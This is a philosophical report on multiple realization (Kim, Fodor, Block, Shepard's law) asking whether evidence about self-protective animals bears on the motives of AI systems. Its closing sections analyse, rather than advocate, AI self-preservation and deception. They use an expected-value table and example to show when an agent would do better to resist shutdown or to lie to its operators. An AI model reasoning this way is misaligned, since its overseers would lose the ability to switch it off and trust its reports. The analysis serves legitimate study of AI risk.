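Even if intelligence alone doesn't determine a system's goals, we could try to infer them from the intelligent beings we can observe. People and other clever animals protect themselves, so perhaps clever machines will too. This inference works only if the generalization is projectible, meaning that the observed cases are some guide to the rest. Kim (1992) argued in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that generalizations about multiply realized kinds may not be projectible.

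Kim granted that mental states are multiply realizable, but he thought this suggested that there might be no laws about minds in general. Most philosophers of mind took it to show that psychology could be a science in its own right, with laws that apply to minds whatever they are made of.

### Green jade

To show that every coin in your pocket is copper, you have to look at all of them, because you can't infer much about the rest from the first few. With a law of nature, a limited number of observations can support a claim about cases nobody has checked. For example, chemists who have tested many samples of copper expect the next one to conduct electricity too.

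Kim argues that "jade is green" looks like a law of this sort but combines two claims, because jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, and then discover from the records that every piece was jadeite. The records are excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite. They therefore support only one of the two claims, though "jade is green" might still be true.

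Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates Kim's reasoning with imagined records of 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, all of whom ibuprofen helped. Everyone with arthritis also has "arthritis or lupus", so the records might seem to support the claim that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus. That claim implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, but the records contain no information about lupus. The same inference would let us use the arthritis records to support a claim about any disease, so something must be wrong with treating "arthritis or lupus" as projectible.

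One might object that we can describe any group with an "or". Every emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African emerald, yet the colour of African emeralds seems to be evidence about the colour of emeralds from elsewhere. Kim replied that the "or" is harmless here because emeralds are alike wherever they come from. We believe that a mineral's microscopic structure determines properties such as its colour, and emeralds share a structure, while jadeite and nephrite have different ones. Our ability to project a generalization from one group to another therefore depends on whether the groups are similar in the respects that matter.

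### From jade to minds

Kim thought pain might be like jade. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If mental states depend on physical ones, this regularity holds because of the wiring of the human brain. Now suppose Martians also feel pain, but their brains are wired completely differently. According to Kim, the human results give us no reason to expect random pains to make Martians anxious.

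A functionalist might answer that human and Martian pains share a causal role. Kim agreed, but he thought this was less of a similarity than it seems. On the functionalist view, to be in pain is to be in some state or other that plays that role. If only three states can play it, one in humans, one in reptiles and one in Martians, then being in pain amounts to being in the human state, the reptile state or the Martian state, and using one word for all three doesn't make them more alike.

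Block's example of sleeping pills illustrates this. Secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different drugs that cause sleep in different ways. Suppose a laboratory finds that many samples of sleep-inducing drugs all cause cancer, but every sample was secobarbital. On Kim's view, we shouldn't conclude that diazepam causes cancer. Both count as sleep-inducing drugs simply because they cause sleep, and we can't infer from that what else they have in common.

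The same applies to intelligence in Bostrom's sense. A machine could share our skill at planning and prediction, but that wouldn't settle whether it also shared our dislike of dying, just as diazepam's sedative effect doesn't settle whether it causes cancer.

Kim also gave a more general argument, based on what mental states can cause:

1. A particular pain can cause only what its physical realizer can cause.
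2. Scientific kinds group things together by what they can cause.
3. The realizers of pain in humans and in Martians differ in what they can cause.
4. So human pain and Martian pain belong to different scientific kinds.

Kim supported step 1 by arguing that if a pain had causal powers beyond those of its physical basis, nothing in that basis could account for them. If the argument works, there is no general science of pain or of any other multiply realized mental state. Each kind of realizer would have its own science, such as human psychology or Martian psychology. Kim wrote that "psychology remains scientific, though perhaps not a science".

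On Kim's view, pain is still real, as jade and tables are, even though there are no laws about tables as such. The same psychological theory could also turn out to be true of both humans and Martians, but it would then have a different physical explanation in each species, and we would need evidence about Martians to know whether it was true of them. Kim advised anyone who wanted a psychology of all creatures to "be careful, above all, with your inductions".

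### Do intelligent beings protect themselves?

The evidence that intelligent beings protect themselves comes from evolved animals, so it is like the records of jadeite. It bears on AI systems only if they share whatever produces the behaviour, which might be intelligence but might also be the animals' evolutionary history. (Experiments on AI systems are a separate source of evidence, as tests of nephrite would be.)

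Kim's argument creates a difficulty for anyone who uses multiple realizability to predict what AI systems will want. Emphasizing how different the realizers of intelligence could be helps persuade a doubter that intelligence doesn't need neurons. But the more the realizers differ, the less reason we have to carry a generalization from one to another. Someone who says that machines can be intelligent despite working nothing like us can't also assume that they will behave like us in other ways.

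The two claims are compatible. An emulated brain would share the original's organization, so for predicting its motives, it would be rather like an emerald from another continent. We would have to show separately that a language model resembles us in the relevant way.

Kim mentioned a version of functionalism on which the law that random pains cause anxiety could be part of the definition of pain. But then, as with stricter definitions of desire, we would have to study the Martians' reactions before we could say that they were ever in pain.

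Kim's argument is equally a problem for people who are confident that machines will not protect themselves. If all our samples of jade are jadeite, we can't infer from them whether nephrite is green. Similarly, the differences between an AI system and an animal weaken one reason for expecting the AI to protect itself, but they are not evidence that it won't.

The fact that pocket calculators and washing machines never resist being switched off is little evidence about a system that makes plans and knows it has an off switch, because they do neither. "Machine" is at least as mixed a category as "jade". A sceptic who won't project from people to AI agents because the two work differently should reject projecting from calculators for the same reason.

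On Kim's view, learning what AI systems want requires studying AI systems, and even then we should be careful about how far the results extend. He thought human psychology is possible only because people are, luckily, similar in the physical features that matter to their minds, though he guessed that they differ more than cars of the same model do. Copies of one language model are more like the cars because they have the same parameters, so what researchers learn about one copy should apply well to the others in similar conditions. It may not apply to a model with a different design or training, and "AI system" also includes chess programs, which have even less in common with a language model.

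### Fodor's reply

Kim's main opponent was Jerry Fodor. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor argued that sciences such as psychology and economics have their own laws, and that the things these laws group together need not be physically alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn that shows the appeal of this position. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can be almost certain that the next digit will be another 1, because we know what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends. Someone who studied only the pedestrian's nerves and muscles would miss the pattern, because people can learn the emergency number, notice a crash and press a key in countless ways that may have little in common physically.

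Kim could accept this as a law of human psychology. Still, it doesn't seem to depend much on how human brains are built, and we would expect the same third digit from a Martian or an AI agent that knew the number and wanted an ambulance. But to make the prediction, we must already know that the caller wants an ambulance. Generalizations of this kind are the most likely to hold for very different minds, but we can use them only to predict what an agent will do given its goals, not which goals it has.

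In *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years*, Fodor (1997) replied to Kim and defended the earlier position. As Block reports it, Fodor distinguished between closed and open disjunctions (a disjunction is a category we specify by listing alternatives with "or"). Jade is a closed disjunction, because only jadeite and nephrite could count as jade. The realizers of pain form an open one, because a silicon creature could be in pain even if none ever has been. Fodor thought Kim's argument depended on ignoring this difference.

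The idea behind the reply seems to be that no list of physical states could fully capture what pain is, so pain must be more than a label for the items on a list. Block thinks the distinction helps Kim. If we can't project from jadeite to nephrite, when those are the only two kinds of jade, we should be even more cautious about projecting to realizers that nobody has thought of yet. The same applies to intelligence, since engineers keep inventing new kinds of AI.

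Fodor's answer to Kim also led him to the question in the title of Loewer's (2009) *Why is there Anything Except Physics*. If psychological and economic patterns depend on such varied physical processes, it is puzzling that any of them are reliable. Fodor took the success of psychology and economics as a sign that reliable patterns exist. If he was right, different realizers can share laws. But until someone explains why they do, it is hard to predict which laws will extend to a new realizer.

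### McClamrock's reply

In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock accepts for the sake of argument that science groups things by what they can cause, but objects to the last step of Kim's general argument. If human pain and Martian pain have different physical realizers, it follows that some classification by causal powers separates them, but not that every one does. Two things can differ in many of their causal powers and still share others, and a science can group them by the ones they share.

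To calculate the path of an orbiting body, astronomers need its mass, position and movement, and they ignore what it is made of and whether anything lives on it. Computer scientists do something similar. While a program runs, the computer may move a variable from one memory location to another, store it on a disk or compress it. The resulting physical states are very different, but they all realize the same variable because they play the same part in the program. McClamrock accepts Kim's point about jade, but regards jade as an unusually poor example of the categories that sciences use.

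This reply seems right, and it means that Kim's general conclusion is too strong, since a kind can have very different realizers and still obey laws. But the astronomers' laws hold for all orbiting bodies because those bodies share the properties that determine an orbit. Knowing that something is an orbiting body helps us predict its path but not whether there is life on it. To predict that AI systems will protect themselves, we need to know whether self-protection follows from properties that all intelligent systems share, as a planet's path follows from its mass and motion, or varies among them, as life does among planets. In his own reply to Kim, Block tries to say which traits carry over between realizers.

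### Shapiro's corkscrews

In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro argued that multiple realization is harder to find than philosophers had assumed. One of his examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was a pair of waiter's corkscrews, one steel and the other aluminium. The difference in metal has no effect on how they remove corks, so Shapiro did not count them as two realizations of a corkscrew, any more than he would if one were red and the other blue.

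A real case requires two things that do the same job in different ways. In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf gives the example of a waiter's corkscrew, which has a single lever braced against the rim of the bottle, and a winged corkscrew, which has two arms that you push down. This difference affects how they work, but it is hard to think of any laws that apply to both. Both remove corks, but that is what makes them corkscrews, and Shapiro called shared laws like this "numbingly dull".

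This leaves defenders of multiple realization with a dilemma. Two things that work in the same relevant way are not different realizations. But if they work in different ways, they probably share few laws beyond what follows from the definition of their job, which gives us little reason to treat them as one scientific kind.

For AI, the dilemma means that we can't predict much from a machine's intelligence until we know how it works. If it reasons in the same way as a person, some generalizations about human reasoning should hold for it, even though it is made of different material. Even then, self-protection would carry over only if it comes from what the machine and the person have in common. A steel corkscrew pulls corks in the same way as an aluminium one, but only the steel one can rust. If the machine reasons in a different way, it may have little in common with us except similar results.

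Other critics have questioned whether supposed cases of multiple realization involve the same function. Putnam was impressed by how similar the eyes of octopuses and mammals are. In 2004 Mark Couch pointed out that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different light and react at different speeds. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complained in 1999 that philosophers describe mental states loosely and brain states in fine detail, which makes one mental state seem to have many realizers.

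"Protects itself" is a loose description of this sort. A person who runs out of a burning building protects themselves, and so does a laptop that turns itself off when it overheats. If we count both as self-protection, the generalization covers many systems, but we can't use it to predict that they will resist being switched off, since the laptop protects itself by switching off. A generalization that used a narrower description, such as "tries to prevent others from shutting it down", would support a more useful prediction, but it would need its own evidence.

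### Eyes made of cells and silicon

Weiskopf thinks that different realizers can share interesting laws. A horseshoe crab's compound eye has about a thousand units, connected by a seemingly random tangle of nerve fibres. Mammalian retinas have neat layers and many more types of cell, and the two kinds of eye use different chemical messengers. But in both, a strongly stimulated light receptor weakens the signals from its neighbours. This process, called lateral inhibition, makes edges easier to see.

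Lateral inhibition also seems to produce an illusion. Where a surface gradually changes from dark to light, people see a dark stripe at one end of the change and a bright stripe at the other, although neither is there. Cats and horseshoe crabs are subject to the same illusion. The definition of an eye doesn't imply that its owner will see these stripes, so this is a substantial regularity that holds across very different mechanisms. Weiskopf notes that some researchers doubt that lateral inhibition explains the stripes, but the different eyes would still share lateral inhibition.

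Engineers have also built silicon retinas that use lateral inhibition, and their electrical responses resemble those of biological retinas. In another experiment that Weiskopf describes, researchers removed a small network of neurons of the kind that controls the rhythm of a lobster's digestion, and replaced one neuron with an electronic one. The network could still produce the same overall rhythm in this small, real version of Chalmers's neuron-replacement thought experiment.

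These examples show that some regularities hold in both cells and silicon, so Shapiro's dilemma doesn't rule out a shared law about self-protection. But the engineers deliberately gave the silicon retina lateral inhibition and designed the electronic neuron to behave like a biological one, so we know which feature the artificial and natural systems share and what it does. For self-protection, we would first have to identify the process that produces it in animals and then find a similar one in the AI system. Weiskopf himself says we have to decide case by case whether a functional category is a real scientific kind.

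### Rosenberg on natural selection

Shapiro doubted that multiple realization is widespread in nature, but Rosenberg (2001) argued in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* that natural selection makes it almost inevitable. Selection favours traits for their effects, so it does not favour one structure over another if both help an organism equally well. Competition adds to the variety, because each new adaptation creates a problem for rival organisms, which may evolve a new mechanism in response.

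Genes are one of Rosenberg's examples. All genes seemed to be made of DNA until biologists discovered viruses whose genes are made of RNA. Rosenberg adds prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, which pass on their shape without DNA or RNA. He expects any generalization about what a functional kind is made of, or how it works, to collect exceptions like these over time. Since thinking is much more complicated than heredity, he expects its realizers to be even more varied.

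If Rosenberg is right, generalizing about how intelligent beings work is risky even if we leave out machines. The animals we know share ancestors and a planet, and an intelligent species that evolved elsewhere might work very differently.

Rosenberg also rejected Shapiro's argument that functional categories are still useful because they help scientists make comparisons. For example, comparing our eyes with an insect's compound eyes can show which features matter for seeing. Rosenberg replied that a category used only in this way groups things that need explaining but doesn't help explain them. If "intelligent being" is such a category, we have good reason to compare people with AI systems, but calling a system intelligent would not explain why it protects itself or let us predict that it will.

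### Is multiple realization rare?

Shapiro and Thomas Polger later developed stricter tests for multiple realization. Weiskopf describes one that uses watches. A digital watch and a mechanical watch are different realizations of a watch because their whole mechanisms differ, but two mechanical watches that differ only in the length of a spring, so that one runs fast and the other slow, are not. Polger argued that the rewired ferrets fail this kind of test because the part of the brain that took over their vision came to work like ordinary visual cortex.

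Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, ask why most philosophers still find multiple realization obvious after fifty years of objections. They suspect the reason is the comparison between minds and computer programs. The same program can run on many kinds of hardware, so if thinking is computation, it may seem that a mind could too.

Polger and Shapiro doubt each part of this argument. Scientists can model the brain as a computer even if it isn't one. We could describe digestion as a function that takes undigested food as input and gives digested food as output, but that wouldn't make the stomach a computer. And if brains do compute, it doesn't follow that anything else could perform the same computation. A description of a brain's computations may leave out its chemistry, but the brain may still need that chemistry to perform them. Some philosophers define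 computation as a process that could take place in different materials. Polger and Shapiro object that this definition assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

They conclude only that we can't take multiple realization for granted, so there may still be real cases. But if such cases are rare, it becomes less certain that a machine could have a mind like ours, because there may be few ways to build one. Any machine that did have such a mind would have to work much as we do, so we would have better grounds for expecting it to share our other traits.

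This second effect would matter most for a machine that had to reproduce human psychology, and less for AI systems that we call intelligent because of what they can do, which is how Chalmers measured intelligence. A system can write a good computer program or win at chess without doing it the way a person would, just as a winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew can open the same bottle by different mechanisms. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it shares whatever makes people want to stay alive.

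## Block's reply on which traits carry over between realizers

All sleeping pills cause sleep, but Kim thought we could infer little else from this about what they share. In his reply to Kim, Block agrees that we can learn almost nothing about one realizer from some traits of another, but he thinks other traits carry over well. He also explains why some traits carry over and others don't, which can help us decide which human traits to expect in an AI system.

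### The Disney Principle

Block argues that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. He calls this the Disney Principle, after the Disney films in which teacups think and talk. Real teacups can't do this because thinking takes more structure than a teacup has.

Some functional descriptions limit what can realize them more than others do. An AND gate is a device that switches on only when both of its inputs are on. People can build one from electronic or mechanical parts, or even, in one of Block's examples, from cats, mice and cheese. But Block thinks there may be very few ways to build something as complicated as a thinker. He guesses that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could think, because it would be too shapeless to hold the necessary structure. He allows that a simple set of if-then rules could float in a soup and trigger one another,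 but he finds this less plausible for a system as complex as thought.

There may also be limits on a thinker's design. Block suggests that the only ways to make a thinker may be those described by the two main types of theory when he was writing. In classical theories, a thinker applies explicit rules to its inputs, as a digital computer does. In connectionist theories, a thinker is a large network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. Today's language models are connectionist.

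Because of limits like these, the possible realizers of thought may be more alike than Kim assumed. Not being a gas is an uninteresting similarity, but Block offers it only as a placeholder for constraints that scientists may one day discover.

### Selection, learning and design

Realizers can also be alike because similar processes shaped them. Eyes evolved more than once. Schoolchildren learn fractions in different ways and end up with much the same understanding. Manufacturers make pens from many materials, but they all avoid materials that dissolve in ink.

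Block thinks that these processes, by themselves, produce fairly superficial similarities. There are no deep scientific laws about pens, for example. Natural selection favours an eye that sees well, however it works inside, which is why Rosenberg expected selection to produce so much variety.

The similarities go deeper when the Disney Principle also applies. If there are only a few workable ways to make an eye, evolution has to use one of them. An eye must bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information it carries, so the part facing the world must be transparent, and only some materials are transparent enough. Block expects this effect to be weak for simple things such as pens and stronger for complicated ones such as computers. He also expects realizers to be more alike in general design than in physical detail, because selection acts on what a structure does.

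### Two kinds of trait

Block calls a trait a "D property" if selection, learning or design produced it while working within natural limits. The D stands for both "design" and "Disney", and this report calls such traits design properties. A realization property instead comes from the peculiarities of one kind of realizer.

For example, some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek. The match is so exact that researchers can draw a map of the hand on the cheek from these people's reports. This happens because the brain area that receives signals from the hand is next to the one for the cheek. When the hand stops sending signals, those from the cheek spread into the unused area. We wouldn't expect the same of a creature whose brain had a different layout, or of a robot with touch sensors.

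In another case, Second World War pilots in unpressurized planes complained of toothache. US Air Force dentists found that the pilots were feeling the pain of earlier dental work done without local anaesthetic. The air in their sinuses expanded at altitude and somehow brought the pain back. Evolution can hardly have favoured this, since our ancestors never had dental work or flew.

Most traits are harder to classify. Pain distracts us, and evolution might favour that because an animal that can't ignore an injury will do something about it. But if a bear is chasing you, you would do better to forget your sprained ankle and run. People also shift their legs to relieve discomfort without paying attention to it, so pain can apparently make us protect our bodies without distracting us.

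Block takes this warning about evolutionary stories from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. In 1979 they compared some traits to the spandrels of San Marco in Venice, the tapering surfaces between the arches that support the dome. The spandrels are a by-product of putting a dome on a square base, though they are so beautiful that they look planned. Block thinks many regularities in human mental life may also be by-products, and that we usually can't tell which ones are.

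A by-product can still carry over between realizers. Builders who put a dome on four arches get spandrels in any city and with any stone, because the geometry requires them. By contrast, the sensation of a hand on the cheek depends on how one kind of brain happens to be arranged. We can expect a trait in every workable design if natural constraints require it, whether or not selection favoured it for its own sake.

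### Shepard's law

Block's main example of a design property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Suppose you try an unfamiliar fruit and like it. When you next reach into the bowl, you will probably choose something similar. In 1987 Shepard proposed that the tendency to generalize from one thing to another falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, write the law as

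g = e<sup>−μd</sup>

where g is the strength of generalization, d is the distance and μ sets how quickly g falls. If μ is 0.7, then g is 1 for an identical fruit, 0.50 for a fruit at distance 1, 0.25 at distance 2 and 0.12 at distance 3. Each step removes about half of what is left, so the first small differences matter most.

Psychological distance measures how different things seem, which may not match how different they are physically. Violet and red light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum but look fairly similar. To estimate psychological distance, researchers ask people to rate how similar pairs of items are, or count how often people or animals confuse them. A computer then arranges the items as points in a space, with similar items close together. Shepard's version requires similarity to fall with distance but doesn't specify the curve, so the curve's shape is an empirical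 finding.

Shepard explained the shape as a result of uncertainty. The fruit you tried lies in a region of psychological space where the fruits all taste like it, but you don't know how large the region is or where its edges are. A very similar fruit is probably in the region even if it is small, while a very different fruit is in it only if it is large. Averaging over all the possible regions gives a nearly exponential curve. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) says the curve should change as you try more fruits and learn where the edges are. Shepard's explanation doesn't depend on what the learner is made of.

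The law fits data from various animals and tasks. Chater and Vitányi's *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* mentions speech sounds and circle sizes, as well as colours in both people and pigeons. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, Ken Cheng found support for it in how honeybees use landmarks.

In a much larger test, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, analysed 605,019 human judgments of photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. In one task, people had to guess how likely it was that an animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme, given that the animal in another picture had it. The best exponential curve for the animals was

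g = 0.844e<sup>−1.525d</sup> + 0.154

which gives about 1.00 at distance 0, 0.55 at distance 0.5 and 0.34 at distance 1. The curve explained 52% of the variation in these judgments, only slightly more than the 50% that a straight line explained. The advantage was larger when people simply rated how similar the animals were (85% against 78%), but a quadratic curve did equally well there. The data therefore support a decline that is steep at first and then levels off, but they are weaker evidence that it is exactly exponential.

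Block expects even an all-purpose artificial intelligence to follow Shepard's law, because a good engineer who made a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and environment would build the law into it. Chris Sims went further in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), arguing that the law inevitably emerges in any system, biological or artificial, that makes the best use of a limited capacity to process information. If Sims is right, an efficient learner would follow the law even if nobody designed it to.

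### Do neural networks follow the law?

An early test found a different curve. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, trained the image-recognition network AlexNet to sort pictures into 15 kinds of animal. For each kind, they chose a central point in the network's internal space and measured how strongly the network responded to pictures at different distances from it. The response fell with distance, but roughly in a straight line. Even this fall is weak evidence, because the researchers had searched for central points that would produce it. When they used the average position of the pictures instead, the response fell with distance for some pictures and rose for others.

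*Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025) reports results closer to Shepard's. The study compared the distances between pictures inside 24 vision models with human similarity ratings of the same pictures. An exponential curve explained 82% of the variation, a bell-shaped curve 85% and a straight line 68%. The models were less accurate for very similar pictures, and might place two photographs of giraffes farther apart than the human ratings suggested. Because people supplied all the ratings, the study shows that the models arrange pictures much as people do, but not how the models themselves generalize.

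Nurisso and colleagues asked three small language models questions such as "If Anna was born in 1580 and Ben in 1620, who was born closer to 1750?" The models did worse as the third date moved away from the other two. Similarity scores that fall exponentially with distance, with a little constant noise, would produce this pattern, because 1750 is so far from both birth dates that the noise would hide the difference between the two scores. However, when the researchers trained a small network to judge distances between points on a circle, its similarity scores fell roughly in a straight line until they reached zero.

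It is fairly clear that networks generalize less to less similar things, but the shape of this decline seems to vary. Block's best example of a trait that carries over may carry over only approximately.

Some of the resemblance to humans may also come from the training data. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 judged the similarity of colours and of consonants in human-like patterns, without any direct experience of colour or sound. It presumably learned these patterns from human-written text. In a companion study of 26 vision models, *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) found that models trained to match pictures with language were among the closest to the human data.

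### Deep learning and multiple realization

It is also unclear whether these networks are real cases of multiple realization. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) describe deep neural networks, which have many layers of units, as the most plausible artificial realizations so far of human abilities such as recognizing speech and processing language. Researchers can use these networks to predict activity in human brains. They have also reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of language models, and this structure seems to affect the models' own grammar. But similar performance isn't enough to show that a network realizes a human ability, as Shapiro's corkscrew example showed, and McGrath and Russin think it would take more work to show this conclusively for a particular network.

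Many functionalists have assumed that if minds are multiply realizable, psychologists can ignore how brains work. McGrath and Russin use chess to argue against this. You can play chess with plastic pieces or with coconuts in the sand, and if you know the rules, the difference is irrelevant. But if you were trying to work out the rules by watching, it would help to notice that the eight pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, because that suggests they all move in the same way. The clue would still be a good one on an ordinary board, even though an assortment of coconuts wouldn't provide it.

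Nobody has a list of the rules that a trained AI system follows. Engineers choose a network's general structure and its training data, but the training process finds the solution. As McGrath and Russin put it, "not all implementation is 'mere'". The same applies to motives. Even if many different physical states could realize a goal, examining one network's activations might help to show whether that network has it.

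Examining a system's internal parts can also mislead. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They had a complete map of its roughly 3,510 transistors. Disabling certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but not another game, because only *Donkey Kong* needed the basic operations they performed. The result made those transistors look specific to *Donkey Kong*. Someone who disabled part of an AI system and found that it no longer avoided shutdown could make a similar mistake, since that part might be needed for planning of any kind.

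Other researchers are looking for laws that cover both brains and networks. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes a theory that treats patterns of activity as shapes in a space with many dimensions. The theory combines four measurable features of these shapes in one formula, which is supposed to predict how well a brain or a network will apply what it knows to a new task. Such a formula could hold for both and still give different results for each, just as planets follow different orbits under the same law of gravity.

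### A matter of degree

Kim and Fodor disagreed about whether mental categories such as pain are real scientific kinds. Block thinks the answer is usually "Yes and no, to various degrees", because it depends on what we want to predict. If we know that something can perceive, we have good reason to expect it to generalize roughly as Shepard described, but little reason to expect that it could feel a missing hand on its cheek.

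The strength of the evidence varies too. Kim thought that the colour of green jadeite is no evidence about the colour of nephrite. Block replies that it is weak evidence, because people call both minerals jade partly for their similar look, and there is a limited number of ways to make a stone that looks like that. More generally, he thinks that any real similarity between two things makes further similarities slightly more likely. If some sleeping pills cause cancer, that is therefore some evidence that a chemically different sleeping pill does too, since it is just conceivable that artificial sleep itself causes cancer.

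By the same reasoning, the fact that people and other clever animals protect themselves is some evidence that clever machines will, but it may be very weak evidence. Block offers no way to calculate the strength of this evidence and says we don't know how strong the natural constraints are. Shepard's law is also an unusually favourable example, because Shepard could derive it largely by thinking about what a sensible learner would do, which is not true of most findings in experimental psychology.

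### Two questions to ask about a motive

Block doesn't discuss the motives of AI systems, but his account suggests two questions about any motive that someone expects an AI system to have:

1. Does every workable way of building an intelligence force it?
2. Did the process that produced this system favour it?

If the answer to question 1 is yes, we should expect the motive in every intelligent machine, however its makers trained it. This is a demanding standard, because a single workable design without the motive would make the answer no. Means-end reasoning may meet this standard, since it is hard to see how something could be intelligent in Bostrom's sense without choosing means to its ends.

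If the answer to question 2 is yes, that supports a narrower prediction, about this system and others that came from a similar process. The process might favour the motive itself or something else that brings the motive with it. If the answer to both questions is no, the system might still have the motive for some reason peculiar to that system, but the fact that people have the motive would be little reason to expect it.

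An intelligence doesn't have to want food, because a computer can run on electricity that someone else supplies. Evolution favoured hunger in animals, but developers don't reward language models for eating, so we have little reason to expect a language model to be hungry, even if it can describe hunger convincingly. If developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, however, they favour a tendency to keep trying until the tests pass. We should expect some persistence from that agent even if other kinds of intelligence give up easily.

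Block's warning about evolutionary stories also applies to question 2. We can easily invent a reason why training would favour a motive, and often just as easily a reason why it wouldn't. To settle the matter, we need to know what the training rewarded and how the system behaves in situations that would reveal the motive.

The Disney Principle could also support the view that silicon rules out a particular motive. If the laws of nature prevented any silicon system from having that motive, no amount of training could produce it. But anyone who holds this view would have to identify what silicon lacks, as we can for a teacup.

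## Self-preservation and deception as means to other goals

An agent can't further its goals once it is switched off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If this gives nearly every intelligent agent a reason to stay on, self-preservation is a good candidate for a motive that every workable way of building an intelligence would produce.

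### The argument in premises

Omohundro and Bostrom gave this idea its standard form. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For self-preservation, the argument goes roughly like this:

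1. An agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. In many situations, the agent is more likely to achieve this goal if it is still running later, because it can then act to bring the goal about.
3. So in those situations, it has an instrumental reason to keep running.
4. Intelligent agents tend to notice their instrumental reasons and act on them, unless other reasons are stronger.
5. So many intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to protect themselves.

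Bostrom points out that people usually value their own survival for its own sake, but an AI agent could value it only as a means to another goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the argument to Omohundro's use of microeconomics in 2008. It stresses that an AI system may have a reason to stay active if this helps it complete its goal, but that this does not mean every AI system will protect itself.

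The premises concern an agent's goals, beliefs and options, not its material. Someone who thinks that only neurons can plan would deny that premise 4 could apply to a machine, and substrate independence answers that objection. But the conclusion depends mainly on premise 2, which substrate independence doesn't support. The argument also avoids Kim's objection, because it doesn't generalize from people and other animals. It is more like predicting that a pedestrian who wants an ambulance will finish dialling the emergency number, and we can make that kind of prediction about very different minds.

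An agent's material can still matter indirectly by changing its options. Bostrom notes that software agents can easily make exact copies of themselves, so they may have little reason to protect any particular copy. If another copy with the same goal is running on a different server, switching one off may barely affect whether the goal is achieved. Animals have no such backup, so in this respect an agent on a computer could have less instrumental reason to avoid being switched off than an equally intelligent animal has to avoid death.

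### How deception enters

Deception isn't on Bostrom's list, but like self-preservation, it can help an agent achieve its goals. Suppose certain people could stop an agent from getting what it wants, and would do so if they knew what it wanted. If the agent can mislead them without too much risk, doing so helps it achieve its goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain little by announcing its plans.

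Bostrom's example is an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi. While it depends on people for computing power, cooperating with them may be the best way to get more digits. If it could later get more digits by destroying people, it would do so. Its earlier good behaviour would have been weak evidence about its goal, since an agent that cared about people would have behaved the same way.

Deception depends on more conditions than self-preservation does. An agent whose overseers want the same outcome gains nothing by hiding its aims from them. Honesty is also useful, since Bostrom observes that other agents may refuse to make deals with an agent they can't trust. An agent might therefore make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check that it has this goal.

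### When is shutdown worth resisting?

We can make the argument more precise by comparing what an agent expects from resisting shutdown with what it expects from accepting it. Suppose an agent's main goal is to translate an archive of old letters by the end of the month, and its operators plan to switch it off tonight. Let

- p be the chance that someone translates the archive if the agent keeps running
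- q be the chance that someone translates it if the agent shuts down
- s be the chance that resistance succeeds
- c be the cost of resisting, on a scale where a translated archive is worth 1

The cost includes anything else the agent cares about, such as following its operators' instructions. If the agent accepts shutdown, the expected value is q. If it resists, it keeps running with probability s and shuts down anyway with probability 1 − s, so the expected value is sp + (1 − s)q − c. Resisting is therefore better when

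s(p − q) > c

In each case below, c is 0.1.

| Situation | p | q | s | s(p − q) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is likely to finish the work | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Resist |
| Another system will take over | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Accept |
| Nobody else is likely to finish, but the operators would notice resistance and cut the power | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | Accept |

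The goal and the agent's own chance of finishing are the same in all three rows, but the agent's best choice changes with what other people and systems will do.

The last row also shows how deception can become worthwhile. Suppose the agent could raise its chance of staying on from 0.1 to 0.5 by lying about what it is doing. The benefit of resisting would then rise from 0.07 to 0.35, so the lie would be worth telling even if it doubled the cost of resisting to 0.2. If another system were ready to take over, the benefit would be only 0.05, and the agent would have no reason to lie.

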